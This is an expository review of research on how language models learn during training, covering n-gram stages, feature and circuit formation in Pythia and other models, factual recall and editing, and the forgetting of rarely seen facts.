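Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found this order in four networks of 37 to 109 million parameters: a GPT-2-style transformer, a BERT-style transformer and two recurrent networks. They describe the move from unigram to bigram predictions as loose, so the stages overlap.

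They also measured when each network learned each of 611 common words. They counted a word as learned when its surprisal, $-\log_2 P$, had fallen halfway from chance to the lowest level the network reached. Word frequency alone explained 91–94% of the variation in when networks learned the words, compared with about 1% of the variation in when children learn them. Part of this result follows from the unigram stage. In a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, chance surprisal is 15 bits. If a word makes up 1 in 64 tokens, a network that predicts from word frequency alone has a surprisal of 6 bits for it. If the lowest level the network reaches is 3 bits, the halfway mark is 9 bits, so the word counts as learned before the network uses any context.

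Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, offer a reason to expect this order. Let $x_{1,\text{the}}$ be 1 if the first token is "the" and 0 otherwise. Its average is the frequency of "the" in that position, and the average of a product is the frequency of a pair:

$$\mathbb E[x_{1,\text{the}}\,x_{2,\text{cat}}]=P(\text{“the cat”})$$

N-gram frequencies are the text equivalent of means, correlations and higher-order statistics in other data. Belrose and colleagues expand the loss as a series in these statistics and argue that the higher-order terms contribute very little at the start of training, so gradient descent can initially reduce the loss most by fitting the lower-order ones. The argument assumes that the loss is fairly smooth at the start, so it motivates the idea that models learn lower-order statistics first but does not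 prove it.

Their test on Pythia is more convincing. They generated artificial text from unigram and bigram models of the Pile, Pythia's training data. In the bigram text, every pair of neighbouring tokens is realistic but longer stretches are nonsense. Pythia's loss on such text fell at first and then rose, as expected if the models had begun to rely on longer patterns that the text lacked. A falling loss on real text couldn't have shown this, because real text contains patterns of every length. Later in training, the loss on the artificial text fell again, to below its earlier minimum. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, presumably because a model can tell from the first part of the text what kind of text will follow.

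Fully trained models still use n-grams. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* reviews studies that found bigram circuits in Pythia and neurons dedicated to particular n-grams in Meta's OPT models, with more of these neurons in the larger models. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) show in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* how a model can build on such components. They studied neurons that continue common German n-grams, but only when an earlier neuron has detected German text. The German detector and the n-gram circuits both formed early and were useful separately. The combined circuit then developed gradually.

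### Features in 32 checkpoints of Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) looked for stages of learning inside the network by training crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. A crosscoder gives each feature a decoder norm at every checkpoint, which they used to track the feature's strength. Some features existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered abruptly around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually, and peaked at various times afterwards.

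The decoder norms seem to be a reasonable guide to how strongly a feature is present. When Ge and colleagues trained separate probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint, the probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the norms. Most features that formed lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Since 21 of the 32 checkpoints are at step 1,000 or later, a feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts until the end is present at 66% of them.

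Around step 1,000, most features also changed direction so much that their vectors before and after were nearly perpendicular. After that they turned more slowly, and their final directions were noticeably similar to those just after step 1,000. The early change may be less dramatic than it sounds, because a feature that hardly exists before step 1,000 has a very short vector, whose direction may be mostly noise and therefore nearly perpendicular to the later one. Part of the change could also be a rotation of the whole residual stream that doesn't affect what the model computes.

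Another of Ge and colleagues' measurements isn't affected by rotation. They calculated each feature's share of the available dimensions, using a formula from the work on toy models of superposition:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat d_i\cdot d_j)^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder vector and $\hat d_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Five features arranged as a pentagon get 0.4 each, which adds up to the plane's two dimensions. If all five pointed the same way, they would get 0.2 each and add up to only 1. In both Pythia models the total fell and then rose around the turning point. It reached about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. This suggests that the features really did spread out relative to one another, although the total also depends on their norms and on how many features the crosscoder has found.

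Ge and colleagues conclude that training has a statistical phase, in which the model learns little except unigram and bigram frequencies, followed by a phase in which it learns features. They cite as evidence that the model's unigram and bigram divergences quickly became small. But these divergences compare distributions averaged over contexts, so a perfect model would also score zero on both. For example, averaging its predictions over every context that ends in "cabinet" would give the bigram frequencies for "cabinet". The training loss is better evidence, because at this stage it was close to the lowest loss that unigram or bigram predictions can achieve. A model that used much more of the context would have had a lower loss.

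The evidence that complex features form later is weaker. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the training step at which each feature peaked. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

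### Why induction features come so late

Ge and colleagues also used simple rules to find features of known types in Pythia-6.9B. Some of their findings about when these features appear in training conflict with the timing found for attention heads.

| What researchers dated | Training steps |
|---|---|
| First rise of induction heads, from Aoyama and colleagues' formula for Pythia's batches | About 390 |
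| Features that respond to the previous token | About 1,000–5,000 |
| Induction features | Mostly 10,000–100,000 |

Previous-token features appear before induction features, which is consistent with induction heads needing previous-token heads. But this order can't explain why induction features appear later than induction heads start to work. If induction heads start to work around step 390, previous-token heads must already be working by then, yet even the previous-token features appear after that step. The dates for features must therefore measure something other than when the heads begin to work.

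One likely reason is the rule for identifying induction features. In a text with the pattern A B … A B, the feature must be active at the second A but not at the first, and it must do this at least 20 times in the 20 texts that activate it most. A new induction head might instead strengthen an existing feature for "B comes next". If B is a common continuation of A, that feature could also be active at the first A, and the rule would exclude it. The features that pass represent repetition itself, which the model may not learn to represent separately until much later.

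The crosscoder also covers only one layer and has 32,768 features, so it could easily miss an early or weak version of the feature. The induction-head date marks when a head's score first rises, whereas a feature's norm may take a long time to become large. Both dates are correct, but the attention heads or the model's predictions are better evidence of when a model can continue a repeated pattern.

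### From word endings to grammar

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) examined which features a model's subject–verb agreement depended on at each stage of training. Pythia-1B's accuracy on the agreement tests in BLiMP rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens (step 64) to over 90% at 4 billion (step 2,000). The model learned easier cases first, handling agreement with irregular plurals such as "women" around step 512, before it could handle sentences where a clause with another noun separates the subject from the verb.

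To compare features across checkpoints, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right verb would change if they set a feature to zero. They then divided each checkpoint's effect by the total:

$$\text{RELIE}_i^{c}=\frac{|IE_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'}|IE_i^{c'}|}$$

where $IE_i^c$ is the effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. If removing a feature changes the preference by 0.6 at one checkpoint and by 0.2 at each of two others, its shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. These are some of the results for Pythia-1B:

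| Feature responds to | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model seems to rely on particular words and endings. Later it relies more on features for whole classes of words, and these features keep changing long after accuracy has levelled off. OLMo 1B showed a similar trend over a longer period.

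The shares don't show whether a feature helps or harms the right answer, because they ignore the sign of the effect. They are also gradient-based approximations, and the researchers labelled the features by hand. But Ge and colleagues found a compatible order in Pythia-160M for sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". In their tests, a few tens of features were enough to maintain or disrupt subject-verb agreement.

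Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, reached a similar conclusion with ordinary sparse autoencoders. They initialized each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's trained autoencoder, so that a feature would keep its place in the dictionary. In layer 4 of Pythia-410M, features for single tokens, such as "century", were present from the start, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. The directions of many features continued to drift after their meanings had stabilized.

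Autoencoders can find features for particular words even in networks with random weights, so single-token features appear early partly because of the architecture, not only because of learning. This doesn't explain why features for concepts take longer to appear.

When features appear may also depend on the layer's depth. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate autoencoder on layer 12 of a 24-layer model at each of six checkpoints. At steps 10 and 100, most features had no clear meaning. Single-token features became common by the middle of training, and features for synonyms and related meanings increased after that. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers existed from the start, which fits the idea that token identity is easiest to find near the input.

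### Concepts shared between languages

Inaba and colleagues studied a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained mainly on English and Japanese text. They called a feature English or Japanese if at least 90% of the text that activated it most was in that language, and mixed otherwise. At the beginning of training, most features were mixed because they responded to unrelated fragments. Features for a single language then became more common. By the end, mixed features had increased again, but many of them responded to the same meaning in both languages, such as one for passages that define a term.

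Bayazit and colleagues found something similar in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens, it had a feature for the main verb in English, but most of the features it shared between languages were for punctuation. They compared the ten features that mattered most for agreement in each language. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly by 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation or brackets. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, so a shared agreement feature may be less useful in Hindi.

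Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, reached a different conclusion about timing. They studied checkpoints of EuroLLM, which covers many European languages, and found that concepts shared across languages appeared early in training and then became more refined. They used activation patching, taking the representation of a concept such as "mill" from translations between other languages and inserting it while the model was translating a different word into French. If the model then produced the French word for "mill", the concept had to be at least partly separate from the output language, because a representation tied to one language couldn't change the concept without also changing the language.

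The two results may be compatible. An autoencoder can give "cat" in English and Japanese separate features even if their directions share a large component, and patching could still work through that component. The models were also trained on different languages, with different amounts of text in each. Körner and colleagues found that how well a language aligned with the shared concepts depended on its proportion of the training data. They also checked the translations by hand and found that some apparent improvements were changes in behaviour, such as choosing another sense of an ambiguous word. A rising score on this test therefore doesn't always mean that the shared concepts have improved.

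### Which country is larger?

The early preference for common words can also affect how a model answers questions. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model could choose the name it has seen more often, always choose the name in a certain position, or compare the actual areas. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a regression to predict the model's choices:

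$$p(\text{first})=\sigma\Big(w_f\ln\frac{n_1}{n_2}+w_v\ln\frac{v_1}{v_2}+b\Big)$$

Here $n$ is how often each name has appeared in training so far, $v$ is the true value, and $b$ captures any preference for a position. France appears about 212 million times in OLMo 2's training data and Brazil about 67 million times, but Brazil has 15 times the area. If only $w_f$ is 1 and the rest are 0, the model chooses France with probability 0.76. If only $w_v$ is 1, that probability is 0.06. If only $b$ is 1, the model has a 0.73 probability of choosing whichever country comes first. The researchers also rescaled the two ratios, which this example leaves out. They measured the importance of each term by how much the regression's accuracy fell without it.

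In the country-area task, all four sizes of OLMo 2 relied first on frequency and then on position. The 13-billion-parameter model began to use the true areas after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did. Across nine kinds of comparison, each with a "larger" and a "smaller" version, frequency was the most important factor in 15 of 18 cases at the 32-billion-parameter model's first checkpoint. These included eight of the nine "smaller" questions, where the more common name is usually wrong. A model with partial knowledge of the answers should have switched its preference on those questions. The frequency stage therefore looks like the unigram stage appearing in a multiple-choice task.

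Chan and colleagues tested whether the data cause these stages by training 163-million-parameter models on natural text mixed with artificial comparison sentences. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the data or were absent, the models did not get past the position stage. With 0.1%, all three stages appeared, and the true values began to matter around step 2,500. With 1%, the models went straight from frequency to the true values. Making the countries equally common in the text weakened the frequency stage, and the models learned the task sooner.

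These experiments are good evidence that the data affect both which stages occur and when. But the artificial sentences had the same wording as the test, so they gave much more direct practice than ordinary text would. The researchers also had to select different passages to even out the countries' frequencies in the natural text, and this may have changed other things about the data. The explanation is less certain for the OLMo 2 models, which had no such interventions and only one training run per size. The order held in most of the tasks, but a position habit isn't obviously more complex than a preference for common names, and some models skipped the position habit. The stages may be better understood as competing shortcuts than as steps that every model must go through.

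### Coarse patterns before fine ones

In one study with an invented language, models seemed to learn in the reverse of the usual order. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained tiny transformers on strings whose core always contained a word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. Each category had 40 words. The later categories also had subcategories of 20 and then 10 words, and each subcategory of P could be followed only by the matching subcategory of Q.

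The models learned the broadest categories first. In one run, these were clear by step 24,000, the middle level by step 69,000 and the finest by step 134,000. Averages over 100 runs showed the same order. At an early stage, a model correctly predicted that some Q word would come next, but often assigned higher probability to Q words that had never followed that P word in training than to those that had. Bayazit's features appear to develop in the opposite order, from particular words to broad classes.

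The loss helps to explain the difference, because learning the broadest pattern reduces it the most. The language has 170 words, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of ln 170 = 5.14. Knowing that a Q word comes next reduces this by 1.45, to ln 40 = 3.69, and each finer level then reduces it by only ln 2 = 0.69. The broadest pattern is also a pattern between neighbouring words, so bigram learning could find it. In this study, "global" means coarse and does not refer to long-range context.

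In natural text, learning a single pair such as "San Francisco" can reduce the loss a lot. The invented language had no such pairs, because the words within each of the finest categories were interchangeable. The models also had only one layer, one attention head and four numbers to represent each word, which left little room to treat words individually. In natural text, the next piece of a word is often easy to predict from the previous one, and models learn this kind of pattern during the bigram stage. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that large models can't begin by learning how pieces of words fit together.

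In both sets of results, the models start with unigram frequencies, which are the coarsest possible prediction because they are the same in every context, and then learn finer distinctions where these reduce the loss. The idea that models first learn easily found patterns that greatly reduce the loss fits the evidence better than the idea that they learn words before categories. But it is harder to test, because researchers would have to measure how easy each pattern is to find without looking at when the model learned it.

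A model can learn several skills at once even when it masters them in a consistent order. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models and tested them on grammar and meaning throughout training. The models learned the skills in a consistent order, but even the skills they learned last began to improve in the first steps. Suppose two skills both start to improve at step 1, and one reaches 90% accuracy at step 1,000 and the other at step 10,000. A study that records only when each skill passes 90% would report two separate stages. This overlap could also partly explain why Ge and colleagues found only a weak link between a feature's complexity and its timing.

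## How facts are stored, recalled and learned

A model that has learned subject–verb agreement can apply the rule to nouns it has rarely seen, but it can't infer from the name "Beats Music" that Apple owns the company. It has to store each such fact separately, find it when a prompt requires it, and keep it while training continues on other text.

A model can produce a fact by reciting the sentence it was trained on, recalling the fact in new wording, or inferring it from other facts. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested all three with invented passages, including one about a government on Mars. For recitation, they took a sentence from the passage and removed its last words. For recall, they paraphrased the sentence but kept its ending. For inference, they wrote items meant to require combining several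 sentences, but some, such as one about the moons where Mars had embassies, only reword a single sentence. The inference results are therefore harder to interpret than the other two sets.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that MLP layers store much of what a model learns. Leaving out the bias terms, a simple MLP layer computes

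$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines what activates it, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream. If $x\cdot k_i$ is 3 for one neuron and negative for all the others, a ReLU layer adds $3v_i$.

This is the ordinary MLP formula with new names, so it doesn't by itself show that the layer stores anything. To test whether it does, Geva's team took 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the 25 training excerpts that activated each key most. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Keys in lower layers responded mostly to wording, such as excerpts ending in "substitutes", while keys in upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

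The results for the values were weaker. In the upper layers, a value vector's most favoured token matched the token that followed its key's strongest excerpt in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. A fact may therefore be spread over many neurons, even if each neuron has a readable meaning.

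### From a name to an attribute

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced facts through the whole network in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. It used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and kept only those that the model completed correctly, about 1,200 for each model.

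Researchers stopped the last position from attending to chosen words over several consecutive layers, then measured how the answer's probability changed. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

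Meanwhile, the model builds a description of the subject at the subject's last token. Geva and Bastings's team applied the logit lens there and checked how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the upper layers, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. Early MLP layers supplied most of this information. Attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the attribute that fitted the relation. The team saw this extraction in about 70% of predictions. These heads often stored associations between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so models don't store facts only in MLP layers.

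*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes relation heads, which promote answers of the right type and largely ignore the subject. Suppose these heads add 2 to the logits of "Apple", "Google" and "Sony", while heads that read the subject add 2 to "Apple", "music" and "headphones". "Apple" gets 4 and every other word gets at most 2, although neither group of heads would single it out alone. Because relation heads promote all answers of the right type, wrong answers of that type often rank highly. Preliminary results in the paper suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

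### Causal tracing and knowledge editing

Kevin Meng and others introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a model stores a fact. They added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored one hidden state at a time from a run without noise and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Restoring states at the subject's last token in the middle layers had a large effect, and the MLP layers there seemed especially important. They then changed individual facts in the model by editing the weights of one such MLP layer.

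In 2023, Peter Hase and others found that tracing results were almost useless for predicting which layers could be edited successfully. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little.

This can happen because the layers all add to the same residual stream. Suppose layers 5 and 6 each add a vector of strength 1 for "Seattle" at the name of a landmark. An edit that makes layer 8 add a vector of strength 5 for "Rome" can change the answer without altering the stored association, if the attention heads that extract the answer come after layer 8. If recall is redundant and spread across separate parts of the network, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) claims in its title, there may be no single best place to edit. Tracing may still correctly identify states that carry the fact, but a successful edit doesn't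 confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

### Learning invented biographies

For *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained transformers on biographies of invented people, usually 64,000 of them. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. A biography had one sentence per attribute, in random order, and each sentence gave the person's name and the kind of attribute before its value. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so a model couldn't pass the test by reciting training sentences.

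The attributes were independent, so a model with no information about a person could do no better than predict the overall frequencies. With 100 equally common university subjects, for example, the loss of such a model could not be lower than ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Any lower loss shows that the model has learned something about individuals.

The main model, with 44 million parameters, quickly reached this baseline and plateaued there. It began to associate people with their attributes only after the plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people.

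Zucchet and colleagues argue that, during the plateau, the model forms the attention patterns it needs for recall. When the model wrongly predicts a birthplace, the gradient passes back through the positions it attended to. If the model hardly attends to the name, the MLP layers at the name's positions get little useful signal and learn the association very slowly.

To test this, the researchers saved checkpoints while training one model. They then trained a second model from the same starting weights on the same biographies, but replaced its attention patterns with those of a chosen checkpoint. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network, because at that stage the first model attended mostly to the words indicating the type of attribute and little to the name.

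A model might also need training on several biographies of a person before it can link the attributes to that person. This would explain why the plateau was longer when the data covered more people, but it can't be the only reason, since better attention patterns removed the plateau without any change in the data. The plateau also occurred in a recurrent network, which suggests that any architecture has to learn to carry information from the name to the answer.

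*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar order when trained models learn new facts. The upper layers adapt to retrieve a fact before the lower layers improve their representation of it. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) traces factual recall in OLMo-7B across snapshots from ordinary pretraining and classifies the model's components by their roles.

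### Common names and varied wording

If the same attention patterns work for everyone, a model could learn them from a few people who appear often and then apply them to the rest. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the $i$-th person appear with probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and 64,000 people, the 1,000 most frequent account for about a quarter of the biographies, compared with 1.6% when everyone is equally frequent. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. However, a skewed distribution slows learning after the plateau, because the model rarely sees most people.

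Training on a subset first and then on everyone avoids much of this trade-off. With 128,000 people, this schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. Training only on 83,000 people would have given 63.3% on the full population, so the gain didn't come simply from having fewer people to learn.

Seeing a fact in varied wording helps a model use it in other contexts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who designed the original biography task in 2023, fine-tuned models to answer questions about people from their pretraining data. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that the models could do this only for facts they had seen in several wordings, and that more variety helped considerably. If a birthplace always follows the same birth date in the same text, a model can predict it from the date or the surrounding phrase. Shuffling the sentences makes those cues unreliable, so the model has to associate the birthplace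 with the name. Zucchet's team likewise found that random sentence order was crucial.

Paraphrases don't help a model recall a fact in reverse if they all put the subject first. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and others found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" generally couldn't produce A when given B, a failure they called the reversal curse. The account of recall above suggests why. Training on "Beats Music is owned by Apple" changes what the model retrieves at "Beats Music", but the model never has to predict "Beats Music" from "Apple". Training on "Apple owns Beats Music" would require that prediction. Well-known facts usually appear in both orders, so the failure is easiest to see with rare or invented ones.

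### Why rare facts are lost

The biography models were trained on little except the facts they had to learn. To study facts in more realistic pretraining, Chang, Park and colleagues resumed training OLMo models from intermediate checkpoints and inserted passages they had invented. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some in ten different wordings, with 100 steps between exposures. Each exposure raised the log-probability of the correct endings, which then fell while the model trained on other text.

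The share of the gain that remained fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of later training:

$$R(t)\approx a\log_{10}\frac{\tau}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of tokens since the gain peaked, $a$ is the rate of forgetting, and τ is the value of $t$ at which the line reaches zero. The 7-billion-parameter model, after 500 billion tokens of training, was given paraphrased passages and tested on recall in new wording. For this test, $a$ was 0.23 and τ was about 87 billion tokens, or 20,800 steps.

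These figures show why rare facts may never accumulate. Suppose each exposure raises the log-probability by 0.5 (an invented value), gains add up and fade independently, and the answer starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Just before the next exposure in a long training run, the result would be:

| Steps between exposures | Share of the latest gain left | All remaining gains, as a multiple of one | Probability of the answer |
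|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 20.4 | 1 in 4 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 1.8 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 0.08 | 1 in 96,000 |
| 25,000 | 0% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |

The spacing of exposures matters as well as their number. By the same calculation, 20 exposures at intervals of 100 steps would multiply the probability by about 25, but at intervals of 25,000 steps, the gain from each exposure would disappear before the next. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact.

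The sharp threshold is a hypothesis. The researchers followed the model for fewer than 2,000 steps after the last exposure, so the zero point at 20,800 steps is a long extrapolation, and real forgetting might level off before then. Their estimates of τ for the 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 72 billion to over a trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint, the passages and the test. In real text, related facts may also keep an association from fading.

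Repeating identical passages gave larger immediate gains than showing paraphrases, even on tests in new wording, but the model usually forgot the identical passages faster. By the end, the two had similar effects. Chang's team think this helps explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models. But the difference in forgetting was small, and at the latest checkpoint the forgetting rate on tests in new wording was 0.21 in both cases.

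Smaller batches also shortened retention. Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 reduced τ from about 87 billion tokens to 2.5 billion in the same test. Measured in training steps, τ fell only from 20,800 to about 9,400, because each step covered a sixteenth as much text. The researchers also reset the optimiser's state for the small-batch runs, which may have affected the result.

Chang and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a fact than their 1-billion-parameter one, but that later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones. Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, found that models learned facts about new groups of people more easily as training progressed. The two findings are compatible if recall circuits form early, because Chang's earliest checkpoints had already been trained on about 170 billion tokens.

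### What happens when fine-tuning adds new facts

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, it lost much of its accuracy on the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people who were rare in the original data didn't cause this drop, and in one experiment it raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

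The model was also already giving overconfident wrong answers about the new people before it was trained on them. This began as soon as it had learned facts about individuals, although it was less confident about people it had never seen than about those it had learned about.

Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, which suggests that the damage was in the MLP layers. A small MLP with no attention, trained to match random keys with values, also forgot old pairs when it learned new ones. A linear memory shows how this can happen. If $W$ is the memory's weight matrix and training changes the output for a key $k_1$ of length 1 by a vector $\Delta$, then

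$$W'=W+\Delta k_1^{\top},\qquad W'k_2-Wk_2=(k_1\cdot k_2)\,\Delta$$

so an old fact with key $k_2$ changes in proportion to the overlap between the keys. As with features in superposition, small overlaps add up. In 64 dimensions, one new fact with a random key does little harm, but 128 of them move the old output by about $\sqrt{128/64}=1.4$ times the size of a single update.

Lack of space is an unlikely cause. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) reports an estimate, from later work by Allen-Zhu and Li, that a fully trained transformer stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when its weights are rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, the 44-million-parameter model could store 88 million bits. The six attributes of each person in Zucchet's data contain about 59 bits, so 64,000 people require about 3.8 million bits.

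In 2025, John Morris and others trained GPT-style models on random strings and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, compared with the 2 bits estimated from synthetic facts. Their figure includes any information that makes a string easier to predict, even if the model can't retrieve it from a subject as it would a fact. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to factual recall, but it comes from models that saw each fact many times, so a model trained on ordinary text may store much less.

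### Which concepts interfere with each other

The linear memory also implies that similar facts should interfere with each other most, because their keys overlap more. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave real concepts such as "dog" invented names and trained the models on statements about them. GPT-2 Large gave the correct completions an average probability of 0.575 when it learned a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, and 0.759 when it learned a concept with the 100 least similar. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 0.807 and 0.881.

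Similar concepts can interfere with each other, but learning one kind of knowledge can also help with a related kind. In one experiment, learning which concepts are types of others improved later learning of synonyms and antonyms by 64%.

Yao and colleagues also extracted a circuit for each concept, keeping enough connections to preserve 70% of the model's performance on that concept. In GPT-2 Large, concepts with more densely connected circuits tended to show larger gains in training and larger losses when the model then trained on biographies. Both correlations were about 0.45, compared with almost zero for random circuits.

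They conclude that models forget more of the concepts they learn most strongly, but their way of measuring this makes a correlation likely even if no such relationship exists. If $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the correct answer's logits before training on the concepts, after it, and after later training on the biographies, then learning is $s_1-s_0$ and forgetting is $s_1-s_2$. Both contain $s_1$, so a concept with a high $s_1$ by chance scores high on both. Even if the three logits were independent random numbers with equal variance, the two differences would have a correlation of 0.5. A fairer test would estimate $s_1$ separately for each difference, for example from different prompts about the same concept.

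## Whether mechanisms persist across training, model size and random seeds

A fact can fade while a model trains on other text, and the components that perform a task can change too. An attention head that copies names at one checkpoint may do something else at a later one, even though the model still completes the same sentences correctly. Whether the mechanism has persisted then depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Two models, or two checkpoints of one model, can share any of four things:

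- Behaviour: they give the same outputs for the same inputs.
- Algorithm: they reach those outputs by the same steps.
- Components: corresponding heads or neurons carry out each step.
- Directions: they represent each feature along the same direction in activation space.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) draws similar distinctions and adds that each kind of sameness is usually a matter of degree.

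The first two can hold while the others fail. Suppose a toy model has two heads and a two-dimensional residual stream. At one checkpoint, head 1 copies the subject's number to the position before the verb by adding (2, 0) for a plural and (−2, 0) for a singular, while head 2 adds nothing. The unembedding vector for "are" minus the one for "is" equals (1, 0), so after a plural subject the logit for "are" is 2 higher than the logit for "is". At a later checkpoint, head 2 copies the number instead, adding (0, 2) for a plural and (0, −2) for a singular, while head 1 adds nothing. The unembedding difference is now (0, 1), so the logit difference is still 2. The model still copies the subject's number and picks the matching verb, but ablating head 1 has no effect, and a probe with $w$ = (1, 0) from the first checkpoint outputs 0 on every sentence.

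The numbering of attention heads is arbitrary across separately trained models, so researchers have to search for each component's counterpart before they can compare the two.

### The same circuit with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four tasks that small models can learn:

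| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | A number above 32 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

The researchers estimated each connection's importance from gradients because patching every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

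The circuits appeared at similar points in training whatever the model's size. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, as did successor heads, which continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" and help with the greater-than task. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned indirect object identification fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the pace of the 160-million-parameter model. All Pythia models train on the same text with the same batch size, so the similar timing across sizes is weak evidence of when the circuits would form in another training run.

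Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost that role near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 was taking it on. The model's scores on the tasks didn't fall. (Some of Pythia's induction heads similarly turn into function vector heads.)

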